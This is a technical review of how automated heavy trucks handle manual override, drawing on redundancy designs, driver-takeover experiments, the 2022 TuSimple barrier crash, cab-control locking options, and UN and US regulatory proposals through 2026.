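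### Daimler's redundant chassis

Heavy Duty Trucking's *Daimler's Redundant Chassis for Autonomous-Truck Operation* (2021) describes Daimler Truck's Level 4 chassis, a version of the Freightliner Cascadia that has two steering motors and a second communication network for key devices, as well as its two brake controllers. A low-voltage network keeps critical systems powered. The backup steering motor receives the same steering-angle request from the ADS as the main one, so it can take over after an electronic or hydraulic failure. Waymo, which was to supply the ADS for one version, had set more than 1,500 requirements.

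Torc, Daimler's self-driving subsidiary, says the brakes on its version of the truck have a pneumatic backup. It also says it has tested the truck without a driver on a closed course at up to 65 mph (105 km/h).

The current version uses the fifth-generation Cascadia. Daimler Truck intends it for series production and aims to enter the US market with Torc by 2027, according to the company's *Autonomous Driving*. In February 2026, Torc extended its tests of the latest chassis to public roads in Michigan (Torc, 2026). In August, Daimler announced a US factory that is designed to build conventional, electric and autonomous trucks and is expected to open in 2029 (Brasher, 2026, *Daimler Truck North America to build largest U.S. truck manufacturing plant*).

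None of these descriptions mentions duplicate sensors for the driver's steering or pedal input. That does not mean the truck lacks them, since the companies are describing equipment for driving without anyone in the cab. But the published redundancy keeps the ADS running, and a driver who wants to take over needs something different:

| Part that fails | What keeps the ADS running | What preserves manual authority |
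|---|---|---|
| Power supply | Second supply for the ADS and actuators | Second supply for the driver-input sensors, or a mechanical or pneumatic path |
| Steering controller | Second controller and motor that follow the ADS | Second controller that also reads the driver's torque |
| Brake controller | Second controller that follows the ADS | Pedal signal to both controllers, or air from the foot valve |
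| Network | Second route from the ADS to the actuators | Second route for the driver's signals, or an override decision made in the actuator's own controller |
| ADS computer | Backup computer | Override that does not need the ADS's consent |

The pneumatic backup on Torc's truck could serve both purposes if the driver's foot controls the air, but Torc does not say whether it does.

Redundancy for the ADS can even make it harder for the driver to override. Suppose each of two steering motors has a torque limit of 8 N·m, which a driver can overcome with about 36 newtons at the rim of the steering wheel. If a fault makes both motors push against the driver at once, their combined torque is 16 N·m and the driver needs more than 71 newtons. The limit therefore has to apply to the combined torque, and the backup has to respond to the driver's push as well as to the ADS.

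## Does returning control at once make the truck safer?

Returning control at once makes the truck safer when the automation is wrong and the driver has noticed the danger, but it can make the truck less safe when the automation is right, because a startled driver may undo a manoeuvre that was working. Most experiments on this question used car drivers. The best-documented truck case is a 2022 crash in which a computer steered a truck into a barrier.

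### Do drivers interrupt a correct manoeuvre?

*Human Factors of Driving Automation* (Britten and Hankey, 2023), a report for a US Department of Transportation research programme, describes an experiment with 36 people aged 31 to 74 on a test track in Virginia. Each sat in the driver's seat of a Ford Edge while an experimenter drove it from the back seat with a second wheel and pedals. The participants knew about these controls, but the researchers described them as a safety backup and an aid to the automation.

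The participants first spent about two hours on public roads, with 20 changes between manual driving, Level 2 and Level 3. On the closed track, the car was following another vehicle at 72 km/h in simulated Level 3 when a cardboard box appeared in the lane. To avoid the box, the car braked with half the participants and swerved with the other half, at about 0.3 g (3 m/s²) in both cases, and the participants did not need to act.

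The researchers had usable video of 34 participants. Eleven reached for the steering wheel, but only two took over, one in each group. Both cancelled the automation by pressing the brake and moved their hands to the wheel as they did so. Nobody used the cancel button. Twenty-two of the 34 were looking ahead when the manoeuvre began, so most of those who could see what was happening did not take over.

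*Do you trust me?* (2023), a journal version of the study, reports that the driver in the braking group pressed the pedal 3.0 seconds after the manoeuvre began, then steered around the box into the next lane and stopped. The driver in the swerving group pressed it after 2.3 seconds but didn't steer until the car had finished changing lanes.

Both versions conclude that drivers who intervene do so safely, but two interventions are too few to support that. If half of all such interventions ended badly, two good outcomes in a row would happen one time in four. In the swerving case, the automation was officially off for part of the lane change and the participant was not steering, yet the car kept to its usual path. The experimenter in the back still had a steering wheel, and it is unclear from the published account who was steering.

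Harsher manoeuvres seem to provoke more interventions. *Do you trust me?* cites a simulator study in which 15.7% to 25.5% of the time drivers intervened, sometimes causing a collision, when the automation braked hard for a vehicle cutting in. In another, more than half intervened during a minimal risk manoeuvre. Two further simulator studies had drivers take over during a critical manoeuvre. When the automation was braking, they tended to brake too hard or change lanes needlessly. When it was steering, they tended to leave the lane or hit the obstacle.

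Instant access to the controls doesn't help a driver who fails to use them. In tests of Level 2 systems, some drivers hit an object even though their eyes were on the road and their hands were on the wheel.

### What a connected wheel preserves and what it disturbs

A connected steering wheel lets the driver correct the automation's mistakes. But people who feel the wheel move unexpectedly tend to resist it, so the driver can also interfere when the automation is steering correctly.

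Bhardwaj, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *The Effects of Driver Coupling and Automation Impedance on Emergency Steering Interventions*, measured both effects in a car simulator. Impedance here means how strongly the motor resists when the driver moves the wheel away from the angle the automation wants. The researchers divided 48 drivers aged 20 to 30 into three equal groups:

- **Disconnected:** the driver could feel and turn the wheel, but her steering had no effect on the car during the manoeuvre.
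- **Connected, strong motor:** the motor added 18.46 N·m of torque for each radian of difference.
- **Connected, weak motor:** the motor added 5.96 N·m per radian.

If a driver held the wheel 30 degrees from the automation's angle, the strong motor would push back with 9.7 N·m and the weak one with 3.1 N·m.

The car travelled at a constant 60 km/h, and the drivers steered it until a pedestrian, deer or vehicle entered the lane about one second ahead. The automation then swerved left around the obstacle. It did this correctly eight times for each driver. In the last trial it failed, either by not steering around an obstacle or by steering into oncoming traffic when the car's own lane was clear. The researchers had told the drivers that the automation would always work.

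| Steering | Collisions when the automation worked | Collisions when it did nothing | Collisions when it steered into traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnected | 0 of 128 | 6 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Connected, strong motor | 6 of 128 | 4 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Connected, weak motor | 29 of 128 | 2 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

With the weak motor, drivers caused collisions in 23% of the manoeuvres that the automation would have completed safely. When the automation steered into traffic, however, five of eight drivers with the weak motor saved themselves, compared with only one with the strong motor. Drivers with the strong motor said they had recognised the fault but could not overpower the motor in time. The differences in the middle column were not statistically significant.

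The strong motor's 9.7 N·m in the example above is less than the 11 N·m that corresponds to the 50-newton limit on a truck's steering wheel. A motor could therefore comply with that limit and still be too strong for a surprised driver to overcome within a second.

These results also show how often the automation would have to be wrong before a connected wheel became the better choice. If *p* is the share of emergency manoeuvres that are false:

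collision rate, disconnected = *p* × 100%

collision rate, weak motor = (1 − *p*) × 23% + *p* × 37.5%

The two are equal when *p* is about 27%. Below that, disconnecting the driver leads to fewer collisions, but the calculation counts hitting a deer the same as hitting an oncoming car. Genuine emergencies are also rare, whereas a false alarm can happen on any empty road, so even a system that seldom makes mistakes could produce a high share of false manoeuvres. With only eight drivers in each failure group, one collision more or less would move the 27% threshold to 31% or 23%.

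Disconnecting the wheel did not make drivers significantly slower to take back control, although Bhardwaj and colleagues had expected it to. Neither the driver nor the automation could brake in their simulator. On a real road, a driver could also brake to limit the damage, even with the steering disconnected.

### How quickly and how well do truck drivers take over?

Takeover time is usually the interval between a takeover request and the start of manual driving, according to *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*. Truck drivers can respond very quickly. On a test track, drivers of a Level 3 truck got their hands on the wheel and made their first response in under 2.4 seconds. In highly critical situations they took 0.81 seconds on average, and whether they expected the warning made no significant difference. Across 755 time-critical takeovers in other truck research,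 99.7% of reaction times were between 0 and 2.82 seconds.

At 80 km/h, a truck travels 18 metres in 0.81 seconds and 53 metres in 2.4 seconds. These times are close to best-case because they come from professional drivers in well-controlled tests. People take much longer when nothing is urgent. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites non-critical takeover times of 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, with a long tail of slow responses that an average would not show.

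A driver who responds quickly may still control the truck poorly. The quality of control shows in how far the truck strays from its lane, how hard the driver brakes and how close the truck comes to a collision. For professional truck drivers, there is far less evidence on these measures than on response time. In a study of two-truck platoons, drivers directed about 40% of their fixations at the display when the trucks had to separate. This is a warning sign because a driver can respond promptly to a request to separate and still know little about the traffic ahead.

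Among car drivers, the quickest way to take over does not always give the best control. *Comparative safety analysis of take-over control mechanisms of conditionally automated vehicles* (Karimi, Barbin and colleagues, 2025) tested 30 drivers in a motorway simulator at 110 km/h. Depending on the run, the drivers ended the automation with the pedals, the steering wheel or a button. In the last run, they had five seconds' warning of two crashed vehicles ahead. The pedals generally gave the fastest and safest takeovers, while the button was the slowest and brought drivers closest to a collision.

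However, Karimi and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which drivers who took over by braking performed worse in the lane change that followed than those who took over by steering. They turned the wheel further, and their times to complete the lane change were longer and more variable. Braking may give drivers more time without preparing them to steer.

The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), the US truck-safety regulator, has planned a simulator study of about 100 commercial drivers using Level 2 and Level 3 systems. The study is meant to examine secondary tasks and the transfer of control, the gaps in the existing evidence on trucks.

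### What may not apply to a loaded articulated truck

The test-track swerve at 0.3 g was well within the car's limits. The same swerve would take a heavy truck to between half and three-quarters of the 4 to 6 m/s² that Herold gives as the maximum before rollover. A driver who also pulled sharply on the wheel could reach that maximum. The finding that car drivers intervene safely at 0.3 g is therefore weak evidence about trucks.

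The simulated swerves would be harder still. A truck 2.55 metres wide has to move about 1.6 metres sideways to get around a pedestrian in the middle of the lane. Making that move in one second takes a constant sideways acceleration of 3.2 m/s² from the first instant, and the truck must then steer back just as firmly. The trailer follows late and can swing wider than the tractor. An emergency system on such a truck would have to start steering earlier or rely mainly on its brakes, so the collision rates from the simulator cannot be applied directly to it.

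A car driver who brakes too hard mainly endangers the vehicle behind, but an articulated truck can also jackknife if its wheels lock, particularly when the driver is steering at the same time. Anti-lock control reduces this risk. It is unclear whether the pedals' advantage in the motorway simulator would hold with air brakes, which take longer to build up force.

The trade-off itself probably carries over to heavy trucks, because a driver who can move the road wheels can correct a bad manoeuvre or spoil a good one, whatever the size of the vehicle.

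### TuSimple's crash in April 2022

On 6 April 2022, a truck with an automated driving system from TuSimple hit a concrete barrier beside a highway in Tucson, Arizona, at about 65 mph (105 km/h). A safety driver and an engineer were aboard, and nobody was injured. Land Line's *TuSimple incident prompts lawsuit* (2022) quotes the most direct account, the company's report to NHTSA.

According to that report, the crew tried to switch on the ADS before its computer had initialised. The "uninitialized vehicle control unit" turned the steering to the left. The left front tyre and bodywork touched the barrier before the safety driver took control of the steering. The contact scuffed the tyre and damaged a radar unit. TuSimple blamed human error and argued that the ADS had not operated in the 30 seconds before contact.

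Other details come only from the press. The Wall Street Journal's *Self-Driving Truck Accident Draws Attention to Safety at TuSimple* (2022) reported, citing an internal company document, that the truck had carried out a two-and-a-half-minute-old left-turn command that the system should have erased. This fits the company's report and explains why the wheel turned, but TuSimple's quoted narrative does not mention it.

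Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University told The Wall Street Journal that blaming human error was misleading because the automated system had turned the wheel. They said the truck should have rejected commands even a few hundredths of a second old and should never have been able to turn so sharply at that speed.

The newspaper also cited unnamed people who said that turning the wheel did not always shut the system off and that managers had dismissed safety drivers' complaints. TuSimple replied that it reviews the risks its employees identify. Nothing public shows that the alleged fault played a part in the crash.

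Neither the company's narrative nor the press reports give the time between the first movement of the wheel and the impact. A rough calculation shows how short it could have been. Suppose the truck had 5 metres to cross and accelerated sideways at 4 m/s², the lower end of Herold's rollover range:

time to barrier = √(2 × 5 m ÷ 4 m/s²) ≈ 1.6 s

If the driver reacted after 0.8 seconds and steered back just as hard, the truck would move 2.6 metres sideways and miss the barrier. If the steering motor kept steering the same way for another half-second before giving way, the truck would move 6.8 metres and hit it. A hold time that filters out accidental knocks could therefore prevent a driver from recovering from a fault like this one.

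TuSimple grounded its automated fleet, began a review and added automated system checks, according to a company statement in Heavy Duty Trucking's *FMCSA Looks into TuSimple Accident* (2022). The crew can now switch on the ADS only when it is fully functional, which removes the trigger for the accident. The public statements do not mention a limit on the age of commands or on steering at speed, the other two safeguards the Carnegie Mellon researchers named.

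The chief executive of Torc, a competitor, told FreightWaves' *Truck Tech* that his company had changed some of its procedures in response to the crash, but did not describe the changes. In March 2023, TuSimple (2023) announced that FMCSA had closed its investigation without penalties and that NHTSA had not opened one. Neither outcome is a technical finding about the cause of the crash.

### Immediate release, gradual blending or suppression

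When a driver pushes on the steering wheel, the truck can drop the automation's steering torque at once, reduce it gradually while the driver takes over, or briefly ignore the driver's input and finish the manoeuvre.

| Situation | Immediate release | Gradual blending | Temporary suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation is right, driver is startled | Driver may undo the manoeuvre | Motor limits the disturbance | Manoeuvre continues |
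| Automation is wrong, driver is right | Driver can correct it straight away | Driver has to work against the motor | Driver cannot correct it |
| Knee or bag knocks the wheel | Truck may lose its steering torque | Torque falls only while the push lasts | Nothing changes |

Immediate release avoids having to work out whether the driver or the ADS is right. This helps because a faulty ADS is bad at detecting its own mistakes. The TuSimple truck, for example, could not detect that its command was out of date. Immediate release suits an attentive test driver better than a Level 3 user, who may have looked up from a screen a moment earlier.

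**Gradual blending** helps most when the driver has to act but is not ready to steer well. *Impact of Haptic Guidance on Driving Performance after a Take Over Request* describes a simulator experiment with 23 drivers at 80 km/h. Boxes fell onto the road 100 metres ahead, and the car signalled the driver to take over. In half the runs, the steering wheel also applied a light force towards a path around the boxes.

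| Task before the request | Drivers who collided without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 23 | 9 of 23 |
| Naming colours on a phone | 20 of 23 | 6 of 23 |
| Picking screws out of a bag | 18 of 23 | 9 of 23 |
| Typing text backwards on a phone | 15 of 23 | 4 of 23 |

The reduction was statistically significant for all three distracting tasks. Reaction time improved significantly only for the colour task, from 1.36 to 1.09 seconds. Guidance mainly improved the steering after the driver had reacted, keeping the car closer to the ideal path in all three tasks.

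The guidance was always correct, though, so the experiment did not test what happens when guidance pulls towards the obstacle. The high collision rate among undistracted drivers suggests that the test was unusually hard, so the size of the benefit may differ on a road.

**Temporary suppression** has the best results when the automation is right. Bhardwaj and colleagues recorded no collisions in 128 correct manoeuvres with the wheel disconnected. A driver who has about a second to react, and is surprised for most of it, can do little to help.

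The same ADS error can cause both a bad manoeuvre and the decision to ignore the driver's attempt to correct it. Suppose the ADS wrongly detects a car in the next lane while the truck is heading for a stopped vehicle. The driver steers towards the empty lane, but the ADS calculates that this will cause a collision and blocks the only action that would avoid the stopped vehicle. The UN exception for suppression has this weakness because it relies on the ADS to judge that the driver's input is creating the risk.

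Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest making the motor firm when the automation's confidence is high and weak when it is low. That would help with faults the automation can detect, such as a radar blocked by snow, but not with errors made at high confidence. A safer version would suppress the driver's steering only if a separate computer with its own sensors confirmed the danger, and only for a second or so. It would also let the driver add braking throughout.

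On current evidence, blending is the most defensible default for a Level 3 truck, provided that a hard push against the motor still ends its resistance quickly. This condition matters because the experiments that favour firm guidance mostly used automation that was working correctly. For a truck with an attentive safety driver, immediate release is the better default because that driver is there to catch the automation's errors.

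### Partial override and mode confusion

After a partial override, such as braking while the ADS keeps steering, the driver has to know which controls are still automated. Engineers call mistakes about this "mode confusion". It is an old problem in automation. Nadine Sarter, a co-author of the simulator study on impedance, published research on mode errors with David Woods in 1995.

A driver can mistakenly believe that the automation is off or that it is still on. If she brakes to let a car merge and thinks she has ended the automation, she may be surprised when she lifts her foot and the truck speeds up again. If she thinks the truck is still steering when it is not, as could happen on Park's Cascadia, she may let it drift out of its lane.

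The same action can also have different effects in different vehicles. In the Virginia test car, pressing the brake was enough to cancel the automation, whereas UN Regulation 157 also requires a hand on the wheel. A driver who changes trucks could act on habits from the last one and get the wrong result.

Training influences which control people reach for. The instructions in the Virginia experiment had stressed the brake, and *Do you trust me?* gives that as the likely reason nobody touched the cancel button. Karimi and colleagues let drivers practise a single takeover method just before each run, so their results show how well each method works when the driver knows exactly what it does. A truck that accepts several methods, each with a different effect, would be a harder test.

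A display that shows only whether the ADS is on can mislead a driver even when it is accurate. TuSimple maintained that its ADS was not operating when the truck veered left, although a computer was turning the wheel, so such a display could have shown "off" at that moment. A more useful display would show which actuators are receiving automated commands, with steering and speed listed separately.

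The driver should not have to read that display in an emergency, but the platoon drivers' 40% of fixations suggest that she might. With a distinct change in the feel of the wheel, she can recognize that she is now steering without taking her eyes off the road. Speed control has no equally natural signal, because the accelerator feels the same whether or not the ADS is also requesting torque. The truck would have to use a spoken message or a tone instead.

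## What happens to manual controls when no driver is needed?

A driverless truck can keep its steering wheel and pedals, but its designers have to decide whether they still work while the ADS is driving. Working controls let anyone in the cab disturb a truck that has no driver to recover it, while disabled controls must be switched on before a person can use them to stop or move the truck. The UN's braking rules are moving towards letting manufacturers disable the brake pedal during automated driving. The US air-brake standard is still written for trucks that have a driving seat with brake controls within reach.

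### Why a driverless truck keeps its wheel and pedals

Most automated trucks are production tractors, such as those built on Daimler's Cascadia chassis, with extra equipment, so they already have a cab. The cab also lets a person drive where the ADS can't. An ADS designed for motorway runs between two freight depots may not be able to reverse under a trailer or cross a yard full of people on foot, so a yard driver does it. A driver may also use the same tractor to haul an ordinary load on a road that the ADS does not cover.

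Mechanics and inspectors need the controls too. To check the adjustment of drum brakes, an inspector has someone hold the pedal down while she measures how far each pushrod moves. A truck without a pedal would need a service command that applies the brakes.

A fault may leave a truck on the hard shoulder with a failed ADS but working brakes and steering. A driver can usually clear the road sooner by driving the truck away than a recovery vehicle can by towing it. If the truck has lost air pressure, though, the recovery crew must first release the spring brakes, either by supplying air from outside or by winding back each spring with a bolt.

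The police may need to move a truck as well. Draft UN guidance, as GlobalAutoRegs summarises it, allows a manufacturer to comply with a "road safety agent's" instructions by letting the agent drive. A later proposal, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, adds that switching off the ADS for this purpose is an appropriate response.

Some trucks have no cab. The Swedish company Einride has built electric trucks with no driver's seat, which a remote operator can drive when the ADS cannot. This design removes the risk of someone on board touching the controls, but it makes all manual driving depend on a radio link.

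### When nobody is ready to take over

A driver who overrides the automation takes over some of the driving. In a driverless truck, the same input may come from an observer shifting in the seat, an intruder or an object such as a toolbox, with nobody ready to drive.

The steering thresholds that suit a driver are therefore wrong for an empty seat. Suppose somebody climbing out of the bunk steadies herself on the steering wheel with a force of 30 newtons. On a wheel with a radius of 0.225 metres:

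30 N × 0.225 m ≈ 6.8 N·m

That is well above a 3 N·m override threshold. If the ADS switched off, nobody would be steering. If it stayed on, a motor limited to 8 N·m could still hold the truck in its lane, but a 50-newton push would overpower it.

Braking also makes loose objects on the cab floor slide forward, towards the pedals. A 5-kilogram toolbox resting against the brake pedal would push on it with about 20 newtons when the truck decelerates at 4 m/s² and 30 newtons at 6 m/s². If that is enough to move the pedal, the truck brakes harder, which makes the box push harder. Under a select-high rule, the box could then keep the brakes on after the ADS had released them.

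The accelerator is worse because no unintended input to it is safe. A box wedged against the pedal would cause a continuous torque request, and a controller that used the higher of the pedal's and the automated system's requests would apply that torque even when the system requested less.

### Live, locked or authorised

| Event | Controls always live | Controls locked while the ADS drives | Controls enabled for an authorised person |
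|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody presses the brake at 80 km/h | Truck may brake harder; ADS should keep steering | No effect | Truck brakes only if that person has permission to use the pedal |
| Somebody turns the wheel | Truck may leave its lane | Motor resists strongly, or the road wheels ignore the steering wheel | As with locked controls, unless that person has permission to steer |
| A loose object presses a pedal | Truck brakes or accelerates | No effect | No effect unless the pedal is enabled |
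| A crew has to move a disabled truck | Crew can drive it if the brakes, steering and engine work | Crew can drive it only if the lock releases without the ADS | Crew can drive it once the truck accepts their authorisation |

Manual controls that are **always live** need the least new equipment and still work when the ADS computer is dead. If an observer presses the brake, the truck slows and the ADS should keep steering. The ADS cannot tell whether she saw a danger or pressed the pedal by accident, so it should pull over, stop and prompt her for the reason. If she turns the wheel, the ADS has no comparably safe response, because the truck has already started to move sideways.

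If the manual controls stay live, a thief could also get into a stationary truck and drive it away unless something else, such as an ignition key, prevented it.

Locking the accelerator is easy because the engine controller can ignore the pedal's signal. The brake pedal may send air as well as an electrical signal, and software cannot block the air. Locking it would then require a valve between the foot valve and the brakes that also vents the brake side when it closes.

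Designers then have to choose whether that valve opens or closes when it loses power. Opening seems better, because a recovery crew needs the brake pedal and pressing it in an unpowered truck rarely does harm. If the steering shaft is intact, a person can also steer, since a motor without power stops resisting. An unpowered truck would then let a person brake and steer but not accelerate, which is about what somebody needs when another vehicle is towing it.

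The steering wheel is the hardest control to lock. If a shaft connects it to the steering gear, a bolt through the column would also stop the motor from steering. The designer could disconnect the wheel with a clutch, or let the motor exceed the torque limit that applies when it opposes a driver, for example by using the Servotwin's full 65 N·m. But a wheel that turns with that much torque could injure an observer who has an arm through the spokes. In a steer-by-wire truck, the controller can ignore input from the wheel.

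**Authorised.** Here the controls stay locked until the truck has identified somebody who may use them, for example by a key, a code or a message from the operator's control room. For a parked truck, a cautious sequence would be:

1. The truck applies its parking brake and confirms that it is stationary.
2. The person identifies herself.
3. The truck cuts every ADS command to the steering, brakes and engine.
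4. It checks that nothing is pressing the accelerator and that the brake pedal produces pressure.
5. It enables the controls and shows that it is in manual mode.
6. It does not let the ADS start again until somebody deliberately ends manual mode.

The last step protects a mechanic under the truck. A British paper that GlobalAutoRegs dates to October 2026 describes a similar function, "remote termination", which disables the ADS until somebody withdraws the order.

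Authorisation can fail when manual control is needed. A truck that checks each code with a server cannot unlock itself in a valley without phone coverage, and an electronic key reader may not work with a flat battery. A police officer at a crash will probably not have a code. A mechanical key in a sealed box would solve all three problems but make theft easier.

The permission need not cover every control. For a truck with a trained observer, a reasonable compromise is to leave the brake working and lock the wheel and accelerator until the truck has stopped, because the observer can brake without being ready to steer. With nobody authorised aboard, locking all the controls makes more sense. A stop-request button that makes the ADS pull over would still let a stowaway or a sick passenger ask for help without taking over the driving.

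### Observers at Aurora and empty cabs at Kodiak

Aurora, a US developer of automated trucks, began driverless freight runs between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025. Within weeks PACCAR, which built the trucks, asked for a person in the driver's seat because the vehicles contained prototype parts. Aurora moved an observer from the back of the cab to the driver's seat. It said that the change was not needed for safety and that the truck would still do all of the driving.

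Such an observer has a different job from the safety driver in TuSimple's truck, who was there to take over. But she sits within reach of the same controls and could grab the wheel if something frightened her. Aurora's announcement did not explain how the truck would respond if she did. If the wheel can steer the truck, the operator has to train her in when to use it; otherwise, she has to know before the truck sets off that it is locked.

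Kodiak took a different route to driverless operation. Its customer Atlas Energy Solutions began running trucks with nobody aboard around the start of 2025, on private roads in the Permian Basin oilfield of Texas and New Mexico. With the cab empty, there is no observer who might grab the controls when startled, but a loose toolbox or an intruder could still move them.

### UN Regulation 185

Regulation 185, which the UN's vehicle-rules forum adopted on 24 June 2026, applies to heavy trucks as well as cars, according to GlobalAutoRegs. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reports that the automated driving system (ADS) must drive at least as well as a competent human and the vehicle must record safety-relevant data. Those records could help investigators establish whether a person or the ADS caused a sudden manoeuvre.

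The regulation cannot take effect before the end of January 2027 because of the six-month objection period, although UN News expected it to take effect in about a month. Under the United Nations notice, a country can also accept the regulation but decline to apply it from the date it takes effect.

The main distinction for manual control is whether an automated feature relies on a "fallback user" who can take over. An ADSF-1 feature does, as at Level 3, while an ADSF-2 feature does not, although GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) makes clear that people may still be aboard. A driverless truck with an observer would use an ADSF-2 feature.

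The user has to be "suitably engaged" before either class of feature hands over control. Under the adopted text, this includes touching the steering wheel and looking at the area relevant to driving. Guidance proposed in April 2026 and listed by GlobalAutoRegs divides that area into the windscreen, side windows, mirrors and instruments.

It is less clear what an ADSF-2 feature must do when a user asks it to switch off. Canada and the other sponsors of the proposal to drop the hand-on-wheel condition warned in September that readers could misread the text as requiring the ADS to start a handover whenever a user requests one. Their amendment, as GlobalAutoRegs summarises it, would allow the handover to start only if the ADS determined that the user was available to drive. If the user then failed to engage in time, another of their proposals would let the ADS cancel the handover and keep driving.

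Under the proposal, an observer who pressed the disengage button would only be requesting disengagement. She might press it because the truck was drifting towards a barrier, and the ADS might stay engaged because she was looking at the barrier through the side window. The proposal protects against a sleepy passenger pressing the wrong button, but it relies on a possibly faulty ADS to assess the person trying to correct it. A working brake pedal would reduce this problem because she could slow the truck without disengaging the ADS.

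These proposals go to a working group that meets for the first time in The Hague on 7 December 2026 and has until January 2029 to deliver its drafts.

### Permission to disable the brake pedal

Regulation 185 governs the automated driving system. Older UN regulations govern the brakes and steering, and most were written for vehicles with a driver. UN News reports that the forum also amended roughly 90 of them at its June session so that they apply to automated vehicles, including those without driver controls.

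The most important proposal for heavy trucks, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R13* (2026), would add a paragraph to the braking regulation that lets manufacturers disable the braking controls while an ADS feature is active. The proposal was due for a vote in June, so it is probably among the 90, but GlobalAutoRegs records no result. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R13-H* (2026) lists the same permission for cars.

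The wording permits disabling manual controls but does not require it, so all three arrangements would remain possible. It also does not cancel the brake override in Regulation 157. A manufacturer could presumably disable the controls only where no other rule gave the person in the seat priority.

Under the proposal, a truck with an ADS would have to pass brake tests in its manual driving mode, because a brake pedal that the ADS has disabled must still work properly once someone enables it. The braking system would also have to report warnings and detected faults to the ADS before an automated feature could start, since there may be no driver to notice a warning lamp.

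The forum had already changed the heavy-vehicle braking rules in June 2024 to allow approval of trucks with both an ADS and a manual mode, GlobalAutoRegs reports. The industry associations CLEPA and OICA proposed amending the steering rules, Regulation 79, so that authorities could approve vehicles without manual controls. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a UN working party approved the text in January 2026 and sent it for the June vote.

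Some vehicles may have manual controls somewhere other than the driver's seat. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R159* (2026) describes a proposal for the system that warns the driver of a heavy vehicle about people close in front when it moves off. The proposal covers some vehicles with a manual mode that does not use a driver's seat and exempts others that have no manual mode on board. A yard worker might steer the first kind from a handheld unit, and would then need a safeguard against hitting someone she could not see.

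### The US brake-pedal proposal

On the same day the UN forum adopted Regulation 185, the US Department of Transportation proposed dropping the requirement for a hand- or foot-operated brake control in some automated vehicles. The change would apply only to vehicles that a human will never drive, according to Claims Journal's *NHTSA Dropping Manual Brake Pedal Requirement for Fully Automated Vehicles* (2026). These vehicles would still have to stop within the same distances, but the test procedures would be different. A vehicle that keeps manual controls would have to meet all the existing requirements.

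The proposal would not apply to heavy trucks. *Trump DOT proposes dropping brake pedal requirement for autonomous vehicles* (Popa, 2026) identifies the rule as Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 135 and names Tesla's Cybercab and Amazon's Zoox as beneficiaries. Standard 135 covers passenger cars, and other vehicles only up to a gross weight rating of 3,500 kilograms (7,716 pounds). The June announcement only began the rulemaking, and the pedal requirement remains in force until NHTSA issues a final rule.

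Standard 121, which covers trucks with air brakes, has requirements that depend on a person in the cab. It requires a low-pressure warning for the driver and a parking brake control that a person in the normal driving position can operate. The emergency brakes must respond to the service brake control, which is the pedal on an ordinary truck, and the driver must be able to adjust their force with it.

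A truck that keeps its cab can meet these requirements in manual mode. Standard 121 does not address whether the ADS may disable the pedal at other times, so a manufacturer that locks it would be relying on its own reading of the rule. A truck without a driving seat has no normal driving position, so its maker would need an exemption or a change to the standard.

Another proposal, which NHTSA made in March 2026, would change Standard 102, on gear selection, for automated vehicles without manually operated driving controls. It may be more relevant to heavy trucks because Standard 102 covers trucks as well as cars, but it would not remove Standard 121's requirement for brake controls.

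Regulation 185 will not settle the matter in the United States either. UN regulations bind only the countries that apply them, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The US belongs to a separate agreement on "global technical regulations", which serve as templates. The forum's template on automated driving is GTR 26. Each country in that agreement puts the text through its own rulemaking and can decline to adopt it if it gives a written reason, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). In October, Garner-Bunch reported that the US Department of Transportation was working to update its regulations for automated vehicles (*USDOT maps the road ahead for autonomous trucks*, 2026).

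### California's heavy-truck tests

California began permitting tests of heavy automated trucks in August 2026, and Aurora and Kodiak were among the first companies approved (Lockridge, 2026, *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules*). For tests with a driver, the state's Vehicle Code requires the driver to sit in the driver's seat, monitor the truck and be able to take manual control immediately. A truck that locked its controls until it stopped would not meet this requirement.

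The Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, are suing the Department of Motor Vehicles over the new regulations. The union has also backed state bills to require a trained human operator in heavy automated vehicles. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed two of these bills, in 2023 and 2024. Such a requirement would protect manual authority only if it also required working controls, because an operator whose pedals were locked could watch the road and call for help but could not stop the truck.

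The law is harder to apply when nobody is in the driver's seat. California then defines the operator as the person who causes the automation to engage, and that person may be in an office in another city. Yet the same section of the code requires the vehicle to let its operator take control.
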